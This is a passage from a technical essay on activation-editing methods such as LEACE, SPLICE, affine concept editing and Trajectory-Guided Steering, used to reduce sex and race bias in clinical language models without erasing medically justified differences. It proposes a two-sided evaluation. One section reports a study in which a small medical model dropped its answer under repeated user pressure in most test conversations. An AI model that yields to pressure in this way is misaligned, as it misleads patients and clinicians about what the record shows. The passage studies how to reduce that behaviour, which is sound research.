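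They therefore used affine concept editing, which moves every patient to a neutral value $b$, halfway between the two averages:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u, \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(m_{\text{men}} \cdot u + m_{\text{women}} \cdot u\right)$$

Here $b$ is 10, so an average patient moves by 1 unit instead of about 10. The edit lowered four models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. These losses are modest, but MMLU doesn't measure whether a model still uses a patient's sex correctly.

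The fourth edit, LEACE (short for least-squares concept erasure), comes with a guarantee. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when both groups have the same average activation. Ablation along $\Delta$ already makes the averages equal, but it usually changes the activations more than necessary. LEACE is the smallest change that makes them equal, measured by the average squared distance between the old and new activations. For two groups, the formula is

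$$v' = v - \frac{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(v - \mu)}{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta}\,\Delta$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation over all patients and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activation's numbers vary together. The fraction estimates how far the activation lies towards one group, and the edit subtracts that multiple of $\Delta$. If the numbers average zero, have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to ablation, as *MidSteer* (2026) proves.

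Erasing an attribute harms a model's predictions less when the method changes the model's representations as little as possible. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech, such as "noun" and "verb", from every layer of LLaMA-7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, which makes the smallest change needed, but to 3.24 with an older method that aims for the same guarantee.

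Researchers erased gender from the representations of short biographies in BERT, an older language model, and used the edited representations to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier predicted their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158. A hospital that fine-tunes a model after editing it should therefore measure the bias again.

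LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and a transformer's later layers aren't linear. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to four image models' representations of faces. On new images, a linear classifier could barely detect the erased attributes, with an average AUROC of about 0.54 to 0.55, but a small neural network still reached 0.86 to 0.90.

### A worked example of lost medical information

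Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the direction for sex is $u = (1, 0)$. The model scores how likely a disease is by taking the dot product of the activation with a readout direction, $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. Having the disease shifts the activation by $(3, 4)$, so it raises the score by

$$0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5$$

Ablation sets the first number to zero for everyone. The disease now shifts the activation by only $(0, 4)$ and the score by 3.2, so the model has lost 36% of its evidence for the disease. Affine concept editing loses the same amount, because it sets the first number to $b$ for sick and healthy patients alike, and $b$ cancels out when we compare them. Its advantage over ablation is that it keeps activations in a normal range.

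The fraction that remains is 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between $u$ and $w$:

$$1 - (u \cdot w)^2 = 1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$$

This holds when the disease shifts activations in the same direction as the readout, as it does here. For a disease that causes a different shift $\delta$, the score loses $(u \cdot w)(u \cdot \delta)$. The score therefore loses nothing if the disease doesn't move activations along $u$, or if the readout doesn't use that direction.

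Subtracting only half of the position along $u$ leaves a disease shift of $(1.5, 4)$ and a score shift of 4.1, but it also leaves half of the gap between men and women.

LEACE can do better or worse than ablation, depending on how the two numbers are correlated. Suppose each has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5. The second number then partly predicts the first, and LEACE leaves the predictable part in place. If the correlation is −0.5, LEACE removes too much.

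| Edit | Disease shift | Change in disease score | Gap between men and women along $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | 5 | 100% |
| Ablation or affine concept editing | (0, 4) | 3.2 | 0% |
| Ablation at half strength | (1.5, 4) | 4.1 | 50% |
| LEACE, correlation of 0.5 | (2, 4) | 4.4 | 0% |
| LEACE, correlation of −0.5 | (−2, 4) | 2.0 | 0% |

LEACE makes the smallest average change, but its formula gives no extra weight to medically important information. A rare disease hardly affects the average, so LEACE could remove most of the evidence for it and still make the smallest average change.

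### When the direction contains disease

In the worked example, $u$ represents only sex. Researchers who estimate it from real notes will usually get a mixture, because men and women have different diseases. If sex alone shifts the activation by $s$ and the disease shifts it by $\delta$ in both sexes, the difference between the averages is

$$\Delta = s + (p_{\text{men}} - p_{\text{women}})\,\delta$$

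where $p$ is the share of each group with the disease. He and colleagues derive a more general version of this formula.

Suppose the true sex direction $s$ is $(2, 0)$, and 10% of the men and 2% of the women have the disease. The estimated direction $\Delta$ is then $(2.24, 0.32)$, which is close to $s$. Even so, ablating $\Delta$ reduces the disease score's shift from 5 to 2.5, while ablating $s$ reduces it to 3.2. If the notes come from a specialist ward where 80% of the men and 20% of the women have the disease, ablating the resulting $\Delta$ reduces the shift to 0.6.

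He et al. show how large this loss can be, though they used chest X-rays and erased a treatment instead of a demographic attribute. They wanted to hide whether a patient had a chest tube while keeping the ability to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). About 88% of the images with a tube showed pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. After LEACE, a linear classifier's AUROC for pneumothorax fell from 0.907 to 0.731.

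The classifier's performance fell most for patients with tubes. Before the edit, it ranked an image showing a collapsed lung and a tube above an image showing neither about 95% of the time. Afterwards, it did so 61% of the time. LEACE makes the average score equal with and without a tube. Since most patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, their scores have to fall below those of other patients with the same diagnosis.

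Belrose and colleagues show that equal average activations across groups are equivalent to demographic parity for every linear classifier, so LEACE has the same problem as parity when a disease really is more common in one group. If sick patients score 5 points higher than healthy ones, and 10% of men and 2% of women are sick, LEACE can equalise the averages by lowering men's scores by 0.4 points relative to those of women with the same diagnosis. For the chest tubes, the shift would be about 3.9 points. The damage is therefore likely to be worst for conditions closely tied to sex, such as prostate disease and complications of pregnancy.

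The AUROC of a small neural network trained on the edited X-ray representations fell much less, from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the information was still there in a nonlinear form. This result is less reassuring for a language model, because nobody retrains its later layers to recover the information after an edit.

### Protecting a diagnosis during the edit

Counterfactual pairs avoid much of the confounding. If researchers change only the patient's sex in each note, both groups have the same documented diseases, so the disease term in $\Delta$ drops out. Karvonen and Marks used similar matched texts. But changing "woman" to "man" may miss subtler cues. Realistic pairs are harder to write for race, because a model can infer it from the whole note.

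The solution from He and colleagues also works with unmatched data. They made the averages equal separately among patients with a collapsed lung and patients without one, rather than across all patients together. The linear classifier's AUROC was then 0.865, much closer to the original 0.907, and among patients with the same diagnosis the tube was about as hard to detect as after ordinary LEACE. The method needs diagnosis labels only when researchers fit the edit. But it protects only one diagnosis, while a hospital note can involve dozens. It also needs enough patients with every combination of tube and diagnosis. Only about 100 of the images used to fit each edit showed a tube without a collapsed lung, which made that part of the edit less reliable.

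*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, a method that protects a chosen signal more directly. SPLICE erases an attribute as LEACE does, but also keeps the activations' covariance with a chosen task the same. In the worked example, it would replace the first number with three-quarters of the second. The disease shift of $(3, 4)$ would be unchanged, and the score would still rise by 5.

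However, the rebuilding meant to protect one medical association can exaggerate another. Another disease that shifts the activation by $(0, 4)$ should raise the score by 3.2, but after SPLICE it would also produce $(3, 4)$ and raise the score by 5.

Something similar may have happened in the team's own experiment. They tried to stop Llama models from using gender stereotypes about professions, such as "nurse", while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". Before the edit, raising a profession's stereotype score by one unit multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.6 to 4.0. Both LEACE and SPLICE brought this to between 0.79 and 0.88, where 1 would mean no effect. They differed much more in how they changed the effect of factual gender:

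| Model | Effect of factual gender on the odds before | After LEACE | After SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

In Llama 3, SPLICE preserved more of the factual effect than LEACE did. In both Llama 2 models, it made the effect substantially stronger than it was before editing. A stronger association may be harmless for pronouns, but it is undesirable in a clinical model that already exaggerates how many arthritis patients are women. Holstege and colleagues edited only the last layer in these tests, and they report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers.

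A simpler option is to subtract only the average difference between men and women, instead of each patient's whole position along $u$. Sick and healthy women would then move by the same amount, so the disease score in the worked example would still rise by 5. This requires knowing the patient's sex and computing the average from matched pairs, since otherwise it will include differences in disease. When He and colleagues tested this kind of subtraction on the X-rays without matching, a neural network was better at detecting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis after the subtraction than before it.

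### Editing the representation or one route

All of these edits change the representation itself. Every later layer reads from the residual stream, so an edit at one layer affects every later use of the attribute. Suppose a model recommends different pain treatment for men and women with the same symptoms. Removing sex from the residual stream might fix this, but the model would also be less able to use sex in questions about prostate disease or the risks of a drug during pregnancy.

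A route edit would leave the representation alone and change only how one answer uses it. For a linear readout, ablating the activation and editing the readout have the same effect on that answer:

$$w \cdot \left(v - (v \cdot u)\,u\right) = \left(w - (w \cdot u)\,u\right) \cdot v$$

The researcher edits the activation on the left, and on the right leaves it unchanged but makes the readout ignore $u$. If $w$ is the readout for pain treatment, both edits remove sex from the pain decision, but only the edit on the left also affects decisions about prostate disease.

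However, the equation also implies that a route edit removes as much medical information from the edited answer as ablation does. In the worked example, the disease score's shift still falls from 5 to 3.2. A route edit protects other tasks, but if $u$ is medically relevant to the edited task, the researcher still has to separate the medical use of $u$ from the bias.

In a transformer, the route might be a few attention heads that carry the patient's sex from the start of a note to the answer. Ahsan and colleagues cite several studies outside medicine that traced gender bias to particular heads or circuits. But a clinical model may not have a separate route for each decision. If the same heads carry sex to both the pain decision and the prostate diagnosis, editing them would be little better than editing the representation.

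The narrowest edit changes only the scores of the possible answers. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) compared this with additive steering on hospital discharge summaries. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether each summary showed that the patient had one of 16 diseases, such as diabetes or asthma, and described the patient as either male or female.

| Edit | Errors corrected | Correct answers broken | Net gain in correct answers |
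|---|---|---|---|
| Additive steering | 2.0% | 0.3% | +3 |
| FairSteer, which steers only when a probe detects bias | 11.0% | 1.5% | +19 |
| Changing the scores of "Yes" and "No" | 17.7% | 1.2% | +146 |

The poor result for additive steering is convincing because Sakib and colleagues chose its best settings using the test cases, which should have made it look better than it was. The result is also expected, since adding the same amount for every patient doesn't close a gap. The larger gain from changing the scores can't be attributed only to where the edit is made, because Sakib and colleagues' method also selects which summaries to correct and in which direction. The net gain also counts all corrected errors, whether or not they were related to sex.

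Ahsan and Wallace also tested ablation on clinical tasks. Setting race latents to zero barely changed the gap between Black and White patients in most of them. There don't seem to be published tests of affine concept editing, LEACE or SPLICE on clinical text. Karvonen and Marks used affine concept editing only for hiring, and He and colleagues' medical test of LEACE used images. A good result in hiring would be little evidence of whether medical information is lost, because race and sex should never affect who gets an interview.

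### Tuning the strength to known prevalence

Researchers usually choose an edit's strength by trial and error. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes this approach as ad hoc and notes that weak edits change too little while strong ones degrade the model. Chalnev and colleagues were more systematic and increased the strength until the model's prediction error had risen by a fixed amount. This rule makes different edits comparable and controls damage to the text, but it doesn't ensure that the text is accurate about patients.

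A natural target for invented patients is the proportion of men and women among real patients with the disease. In *Training-Free Instruction TTS Gender Bias Calibration Using Model-Adaptive Steering*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tuned additive steering to a target proportion of female voices in text-to-speech systems. These systems read text aloud in a voice that matches a description, such as "experienced software engineer", and often choose a stereotyped gender. The researchers tried different steering strengths on 500 descriptions, chose the one that brought the share of female voices closest to 50%, and tested it on 12,800 others.

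In one system, the share of female voices fell from 78.1% to 52.4%. Across all four systems, the gap between the female share and 50% shrank from 11.5–28.1 percentage points to 0.8–5.9. The right strength varied widely. One system needed $\alpha = -0.25$, while at −1 every voice was female and at +1 every voice was male.

A good overall average can hide large errors. In another system, 51.3% of the voices were female after tuning, but the figure was 71.8% for descriptions of careers and 33.8% for descriptions that combined three traits. Chen and colleagues also tried LEACE, tuning how much of the edit to apply, but in the first system it left 74.8% of the voices female even at full strength. LEACE erases information about gender, but the system must still produce a voice, and LEACE doesn't make it produce each gender half the time.

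A clinical version would replace 50% with the true share for each disease, but no one seems to have published one. Tuning it could be difficult. When Ahsan and colleagues patched "Male" into OLMo, normal strength had little effect, while double strength made every multiple sclerosis and sarcoidosis patient male. The true shares of men are about 24% and 36%, so the right strengths are probably between normal and double, and may differ between the two diseases.

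For a real patient, whose sex is already in the chart, the target is the justified difference, $D^*$. If the edit shrinks the model's actual difference, $D$, in proportion to its strength $\lambda$, the right strength is

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{D^*}{D}$$

When the model's gap is 15 percentage points and the justified gap is 10, $\lambda$ should be one third. At that strength, the disease in the worked example would still raise the score by 4.4. The edit should be at full strength when the task is to find a documented diagnosis in a chart, because the justified gap is zero. If the model understates a real difference, $\lambda$ has to be negative to widen the gap. A hospital that applies the same strength to every note will therefore correct some answers and make others worse.

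## Correcting only the cases that need it

One way to avoid damaging good answers is to decide case by case whether to intervene. Researchers have had some success with this on discharge summaries, but they based the decision on signs of bias or error, not on whether the patient's sex mattered medically. They could prompt a model to judge medical relevance, but models have so far done this unreliably.

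### Steering only when a probe detects bias

FairSteer, which Li, Fan and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a steering vector only when a probe detects bias. As Sakib and colleagues describe it, FairSteer trains a linear probe at each layer to recognise biased activations, using counterfactual pairs. While the model answers, the probe gives each activation $v$ a bias score $p(v)$, and the edit depends on whether that score passes a threshold $t$:

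$$v' = \begin{cases} v + \alpha d & \text{if } p(v) > t \\ v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is its strength. Unlike ordinary additive steering, FairSteer can close the gap between two patients, because if the probe flags only the woman's activation, only hers moves.

Whether this method corrects the right cases depends on what the probe has learned to treat as bias. If its training examples are labeled so that any reaction to a patient's sex is biased, the probe could flag a model for considering ovarian torsion only in women.

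*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) describes a slightly earlier form of conditional edit. The method compares the model's activation with a "condition vector" and steers only if the two are similar enough, or different enough. It works well only with the right layer, threshold and direction of comparison, so a conditional edit has more settings to get wrong than a constant one.

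### How Trajectory-Guided Steering works

Sakib and colleagues wanted a method that needs neither counterfactual pairs nor a probe. Their alternative, Trajectory-Guided Steering, uses only the way the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" develops from layer to layer:

1. The model reads a discharge summary and a question, such as whether the patient has diabetes. At every layer, the researchers apply the model's final step, which turns an activation into scores for possible next words, as if the model had to answer at that point. (This technique is called the logit lens.) The score for "Yes" minus the score for "No" is the lead at that layer.
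2. They pick an early layer, just before the model starts to commit to an answer, and compare its lead with the lead at the last layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the early layer is typically layer 14 of 32.
3. If the two layers favour different answers, they leave the case alone. If both favour the same answer and the lead has grown by more than 0.5, they reinforce that answer. If both favour "Yes" but the lead hasn't grown by that much, they oppose it. They never oppose a "No".
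4. To reinforce or oppose an answer, they run the model again and shift the final scores of "Yes" and "No".

If $m_e$ is the early lead and $m_l$ the late one, the new lead is

$$m' = m_l + 2\alpha e, \qquad e = \begin{cases} m_e & \text{to reinforce} \\ -m_e & \text{to oppose} \\ 0 & \text{to leave alone} \end{cases}$$

In the main test $\alpha$ is 0.5, so the method simply adds or subtracts the early lead. Here are four made-up cases:

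| Early lead of "Yes" | Late lead of "Yes" | Action | New lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.0 | Reinforce | 3.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | Oppose | −0.3 |
| 0.8 | −1.5 | Leave alone | −1.5 |
| −1.0 | −1.2 | Leave alone | −1.2 |

Only the second case changes from "Yes" to "No". At this strength, steering against an answer reverses it only when that answer's lead has shrunk between the two layers.

The method reads the model's internal activations but changes only the scores of the possible answers, so it isn't steering in the usual sense, despite its name. It therefore works for questions with a fixed set of answers but not for writing a summary or an open-ended list of diagnoses.

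Steering opposes a stalled "Yes" because, in these cases, wrong answers gained less of a lead in the later layers than correct ones did. Sakib and colleagues explain that reinforcing an answer can also correct errors because, in most errors of this type, the layers favour the correct answer but the model writes a different one. If the model always wrote its highest-scoring answer, increasing the lead of a "Yes" that was already ahead of "No" couldn't change the output.

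That could happen when the model answers "Questionable", a third option in the prompt, or when it chooses its words partly at random. If many of the corrections changed "Questionable" to "Yes", the method may partly be reducing the model's overuse of "Questionable". If the model chose its words partly at random, some of the differences between the male and female versions would also be due to chance.

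### Errors fixed and answers broken

Sakib and colleagues tested the method on 16 diseases, using 243 to 598 summaries for each. They gave Llama-3.1-8B every summary twice, once with the sentence "The patient is a male" and once with "female". They didn't change the summary itself, so one of the two added sentences could contradict it.

That one word changed 25.1% of the answers overall and 53.5% of those about hypertension, a high rate for a question about what a patient's record shows.

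The fix rate is the share of wrong answers that became correct, and the break rate is the share of correct answers that became wrong. Trajectory-Guided Steering fixed 17.7% of errors and broke 1.3% of correct answers. Comparing these rates makes the method look better than it is, because the model had far more correct answers to break than errors to fix. The published figures imply about 2,200 errors and 14,900 correct answers before steering, so the method fixed roughly 390 answers and broke 190, or about one for every two it fixed. The model's error rate fell from about 13% to 12%.

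The same arithmetic explains why FairSteer had a net gain of only 19 answers in the earlier comparison, against 146 for Trajectory-Guided Steering, even though it broke just 1.5% of correct answers. When Sakib and colleagues doubled the steering strength, their method fixed 29.7% of errors on the full dataset, but the share of correct answers it broke rose to 4.3%, so its net gain fell from 201 to 21.

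The average also doesn't show how much the results varied by disease. The number of correct answers rose by 77 for diabetes and 75 for hypertension, but fell for five of the 16 diseases. The largest drop was 39, for venous insufficiency (poor blood flow in the leg veins).

Answers also became less dependent on the patient's stated sex, especially for the most affected diseases:

| Disease | Answers that changed with the gender word, before | After |
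|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| Heart failure | 37.9% | 28.0% |
| Diabetes | 35.1% | 21.5% |
| Depression | 29.6% | 27.8% |
| Venous insufficiency | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| All 16 diseases | 25.1% | 21.5% |

This improvement doesn't seem to be a side effect of correcting errors in general. The method fixed 19.8% of the errors that occurred with only one of the two gender words, but only 4.9% of those that occurred with both. To check whether the first kind was easier to fix, Sakib and colleagues pushed every wrong answer equally hard towards the correct one. That fixed 13.7% of the first kind and 14.8% of the second.

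Choosing which cases to correct was also essential. When Sakib and colleagues applied the correction to every summary, the share of correct "Yes" answers that it made wrong rose from 0.1% to 6.4%. Shifting every answer by the same fixed amount did more harm than good at every strength they tried and in both directions. These results are good evidence for selective correction, at least in models of this size. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B also gained correct answers, but the team tested no larger models.

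### A rule that ignores medical relevance

Trajectory-Guided Steering doesn't account for whether sex is relevant to a question. Sakib and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since the method can correct errors without anyone knowing what caused them. But the method also can't distinguish a justified difference in answers from an unjustified one. The researchers avoided this problem by choosing 16 diseases for which they considered sex irrelevant, so any answer that changed with the gender word counted as an error.

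Even for these diseases, the justified difference may not be exactly zero. A patient's sex shouldn't affect whether a chart documents a disease, but this prompt also asked the model to consider "implicit clinical indicators", which makes the task closer to diagnosis. Gout is more common in men, so if a summary only hints at it, a slightly higher probability for a man would be reasonable.

The method can also widen a gap between patients. Suppose the first two cases in the table of made-up examples are a man and a woman with the same findings. Both start with a lead of 1.2 for "Yes", which grows to 2.0 for the man and shrinks to 0.9 for the woman. The method reinforces the man's answer and opposes the woman's, so the gap between them grows from 1.1 to 3.5, and the woman's answer becomes "No". If the original gap was small and medically justified, the method has exaggerated it. Something like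 this could explain why answers about venous insufficiency became more dependent on the patient's sex.

### Prompts that add demographics

A prompt is much easier to change than an activation, and anyone can use one with a commercial model. But the three prompts that Sakib and colleagues tried all made Llama less accurate. Telling it to rely strictly on documented clinical findings left it with 126 fewer correct answers overall, and telling it to be objective left it with 83 fewer. Asking it to reason step by step turned 47.5% of its correct answers into wrong ones, though some of these may have been invalid answers, which also counted as wrong.

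Prompting did better than removing race latents in most of Ahsan and Wallace's tests. But those tests measured the gap between the model's answers for two patients, and a prompt can shrink that gap while making both answers less accurate.

Prompts can also introduce demographics into cases that didn't mention them. Mardian and Liu (2026), in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, tested 47 models on 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions. They added one sentence to each question, such as an instruction to account for disparities affecting racial minorities and LGBTQ+ patients. The share of responses that introduced a demographic attribute missing from the question rose from 0.7% to 33.1%, with increases in every model. Of the responses that did so, 61% introduced race or ethnicity and 52% introduced socioeconomic status.

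The equity content seems to be the cause, because an irrelevant extra instruction left the rate at 0.7%. The equity prompts also produced a median of 18 times as many additions as equally long prompts about avoiding diagnostic errors. The rate varied widely with the wording of the equity prompt, from 14% to 56%.

In 91% of the additions, the model made a general statement about a population, such as which groups have higher rates of a disease. It assigned an invented attribute to the patient in only 0.71% of all responses to the equity prompts. Very few responses therefore fit Mardian and Liu's description of the additions as rewriting who the patient is.

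In 2.4% of responses, the added demographics changed the answer, almost always to a wrong one. In one example, a 40-year-old woman had a painless swelling in her neck and symptoms of an overactive thyroid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed silent thyroiditis without the equity prompt. With it, the model discussed disease rates in Black and Hispanic women, although the question didn't give her race, and chose Hashimoto's thyroiditis.

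Overall accuracy fell by less than these figures suggest, from 72.8% to 72.0%. Either the prompt also corrected some answers, or Mardian and Liu's judge model attributed some errors to demographics that would have happened anyway. The loss is small, but the prompt also made the models more likely to discuss race in cases that didn't mention it. A hospital that wants to reduce the influence of race should be careful about adding general equity instructions to its prompts.

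### Asking first whether a difference matters

General fairness prompts push a model towards treating groups more alike or more differently in every case. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tried to avoid this by splitting the task in two. The model first decides whether two groups should be treated equally or differently in the given situation, then answers the question with that decision in the prompt. They argue that models can often recognise relevant differences but default to the easier rule of equal treatment when they have to do both steps at once.

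The two-stage method had the highest score for difference awareness (DiffAware) in 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, even though one competing method included worked examples from the same benchmark. The tests covered ten models and the four normative benchmarks from Wang and colleagues' study of difference awareness, which cover stereotypes, offensive statements, affirmative action and cultural appropriation.

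These gains are weak evidence that the models made good judgements in the first stage. Half of the questions required treating groups differently, but Llama-3-8B chose "different" for at least 98.9% of the questions in every benchmark. A model that nearly always chooses "different" will tend to do well on DiffAware, which excludes the questions where groups should be treated equally.

Newer models had similar problems. GPT-5.6 Luna chose "different" for 97% of the affirmative action questions but only 11% of those about cultural appropriation.

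The second stage didn't always follow the first, either. Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' own decisions with the correct ones, then with the opposite ones. Correct decisions led to better answers on the affirmative action and cultural appropriation benchmarks. On the other two, the decision's correctness made little difference, and Qwen3-8B sometimes did better with the wrong one. So even a perfect judgement about relevance may not improve the answer if it is passed on only through a prompt. Editing the model's activations might apply the judgement more reliably.

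Zhang and colleagues also looked for neurons involved in this judgement. For each question, they changed only the decision in the prompt and recorded which neurons responded most. Removing the 100 most responsive neurons in each layer reduced DiffAware by 17% on average and the corresponding score for equal treatment by 35%. Removing the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

Researchers might therefore be able to use a probe on these neurons to detect whether the model is treating a difference as relevant. However, the neurons were found through the words that express the decision in the prompt, so they may respond mainly to those words. The paper leaves steering these neurons to future work, and none of its benchmarks is medical.

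### Using relevance as a switch

A natural next step would be to judge whether sex matters in a case and remove it from the activations only if it doesn't. The judgement wouldn't have to be perfect. Suppose sex is relevant in 200 of 1,000 cases, and removing it would fix 40 answers among the other 800 but break 60 among the 200. Removing it everywhere gives a net loss of 20 correct answers. If the judgement is right 80% of the time for both kinds of case, removing sex only where it is judged irrelevant fixes 32 answers and breaks 12, a net gain of 20. In this example, the selective edit helps only if the judgement is right more than 60% of the time.

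Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, asked six models to diagnose 117 published cases and say whether the patient's gender was relevant to the diagnosis. Each model answered as a female doctor, as a male doctor and as a doctor of unspecified gender. The doctor's gender shouldn't affect the answer.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the model in Sakib and colleagues' main test, the three answers about relevance agreed in only 59% of cases. When they disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the model's average accuracy was at most about 86% and may have been much lower. The disagreement was partly systematic, because the male persona consistently judged gender relevant more often than the female one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers agreed in 81% of cases and GPT-4.1's in over 90%.

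The models were more consistent when Liu, Ke and colleagues asked whether gender was necessary for the diagnosis. Most gave consistent answers in over 95% of cases, but Llama still did so in only 79%. Some answers also contradicted each other. Anything necessary for a diagnosis must also be relevant to it, yet for infectious diseases, Llama with no assigned gender called the patient's gender relevant in 40% of cases and necessary in 60%.

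The study also didn't check whether GPT-4.1's judgements were medically correct, so they could be consistent but wrong. *MedQA-MM* (2026), which uses a model to judge whether social and demographic details matter in exam questions, treats such judgements as provisional until a clinician has reviewed them. That seems like the right standard for any judgement that decides whether an edit is applied.

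The model that makes the judgement does not have to be the one that is edited. A hospital could ask a stronger commercial model whether sex matters, then edit the activations of an open model. Instead of editing activations, it could use the judgement to decide when to delete the patient's sex from the text, but *Calibrated?* (2026) points out that models can often infer a deleted attribute from details such as family history.

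A bigger problem is that relevance is a matter of degree. Sex is relevant to rheumatoid arthritis, so correctly classifying it as relevant would turn the edit off and leave the model's exaggerated association between the disease and women in place. An on-off switch can remove unwarranted reactions to a patient's sex, but correcting an exaggerated difference requires a partial edit.

Image researchers have built methods that apply an edit only to some prompts, but these detect whether an attribute is stated, not whether it is relevant. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) balances the gender of people in generated images. It measures how far the model's early activations lie along the direction for each gender. If a value is above a threshold, as for "a photo of a male doctor", it makes no edit. Otherwise, as for "a photo of a doctor", it removes the existing gender signal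 and adds a randomly chosen gender.

*BioPro* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar threshold for image captions. In one example, it changes "a young man" on a skateboard to "a person" because the photo doesn't clearly show the skateboarder's gender, but leaves the description of a clearly visible woman unchanged.

Neither switch would work for most clinical notes. They nearly always include the patient's sex, so the edit would stay off even when sex was irrelevant to the question.

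The closest medical test is about something other than demographics. Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, wanted models to stick to the patient's record when a user insists on something false. Two detectors read the user's latest message and rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly it makes an unsupported claim or puts pressure on the model. These ratings set the strength of two separate edits to selected attention heads:

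$$v' = v + \alpha_1 r_1 d_1 + \alpha_2 r_2 d_2$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two ratings, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the steering directions, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are their maximum strengths. For an ordinary question, both ratings should be close to zero, so the model answers almost as usual. In 600 conversations, a user repeatedly pressed a small medical model to change its answer. The unedited model changed its answer in 570 of them. With the edits, the model kept its answer longer in 551 conversations.

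This shows that a detector can control an activation edit while a model answers questions about patient records. The continuous rating would also suit demographics better than an on-off switch, because it allows partial edits. But Tripathi and colleagues had an easier detection problem, because pressure from a user is visible in the message, while deciding whether sex matters requires medical knowledge about the case.

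There doesn't seem to be a published test in which a judgement about medical relevance controls a demographic edit on clinical cases. Ahsan and Wallace have a similar aim, since they say they don't want to stop a model from using race altogether. But they made the judgement themselves by choosing tasks where they thought race shouldn't matter, then removed the same latents in every case.

Hospitals could start more simply by letting clinicians set the edit's strength for each task. Software that extracts diagnoses from charts could always use a full edit for sex, while a tool that recommends epilepsy drugs would use none. This wouldn't handle exceptions within a task, such as a woman whose ovaries have been removed, but it would avoid depending on a model whose relevance judgments vary with its assigned gender.

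## Testing an edit on cases where demographics matter and cases where they do not

A test of any edit has to check whether it removes unjustified differences without removing justified ones. Most bias tests can't show this because they only include cases where sex doesn't matter, so an edit that completely erases a patient's sex can pass them. A fair test also needs cases in which sex should change the answer.

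### A two-sided test, step by step

1. Build counterfactual pairs. Change the patient's sex, race or age and whatever has to change with it, such as pronouns, but leave the findings alone. Discard pairs in which one version makes no medical sense.
2. Ask clinicians to label the justified difference for each pair before they see any of the model's answers. They should give a direction and a range, such as "5 to 15 percentage points higher for the man".
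3. Divide the pairs into irrelevant cases, where the justified difference is zero, and relevant cases. Use some pairs of each kind to choose the edit's settings, and keep the rest for the final test.
4. For each kind of case, measure the model's accuracy, its calibration, and the size and direction of the difference between the two patients.
5. Check that the edited model still writes fluently and answers ordinary medical questions correctly.
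6. Run the same cases with no edit, with a prompt, and with a random edit that changes the activations by the same amount.
7. Report the results for each group of patients, with their uncertainty.

Pairs of notes that differ only in the patient's sex work well for testing conditions that both sexes can have, such as gout or a heart attack. If a note describes an enlarged prostate, changing "man" to "woman" usually makes the note contradictory. Researchers can test sex-specific conditions like this with single notes, by checking whether the edited model still identifies the disease.

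The clinicians' labels are probably the hardest part to get. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, planned to have an independent clinician approve a range of acceptable actions for each task. By publication, one geriatrician had reviewed four draft ranges, two of them outside her specialty, and the researchers used none of them. They also listed in advance which demographic differences are medically defensible for each task, but only to exclude those combinations of task and demographic from their claims about bias. A test of an edit should include these combinations, because they show whether the edit removes differences that are medically correct.

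Testing calibration requires real patients, because invented ones have no outcomes to compare with the model's predictions. It also requires many patients. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 50 patients a 20% risk of a disease, the share who have it will typically differ from 20% by about 6 percentage points by chance.

When a model fails a case where demographics matter, it may have ignored the demographic difference or never learned it. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues left factual questions out of their tests of difference awareness. Comparing the edited model with the unedited one mostly solves this problem, because both learned the same medical facts. The measures from earlier steering studies can't replace this comparison, because the rewrite score measures control over the output and the fractional logit difference decrease doesn't compare the two patients.

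### An invented example

Suppose researchers test two edits on 500 cases where the patient's sex is medically relevant and 500 where it is not (the numbers are invented). A global edit removes the patient's sex in every case, while a selective edit removes it only when it seems irrelevant.

| | Irrelevant cases where the answer wrongly changes | Relevant cases where the answers differ correctly | Cases handled correctly | Net change |
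|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 60 | 400 | 840 | |
| Global edit | 15 | 225 | 710 | −130 |
| Selective edit | 30 | 390 | 860 | +20 |

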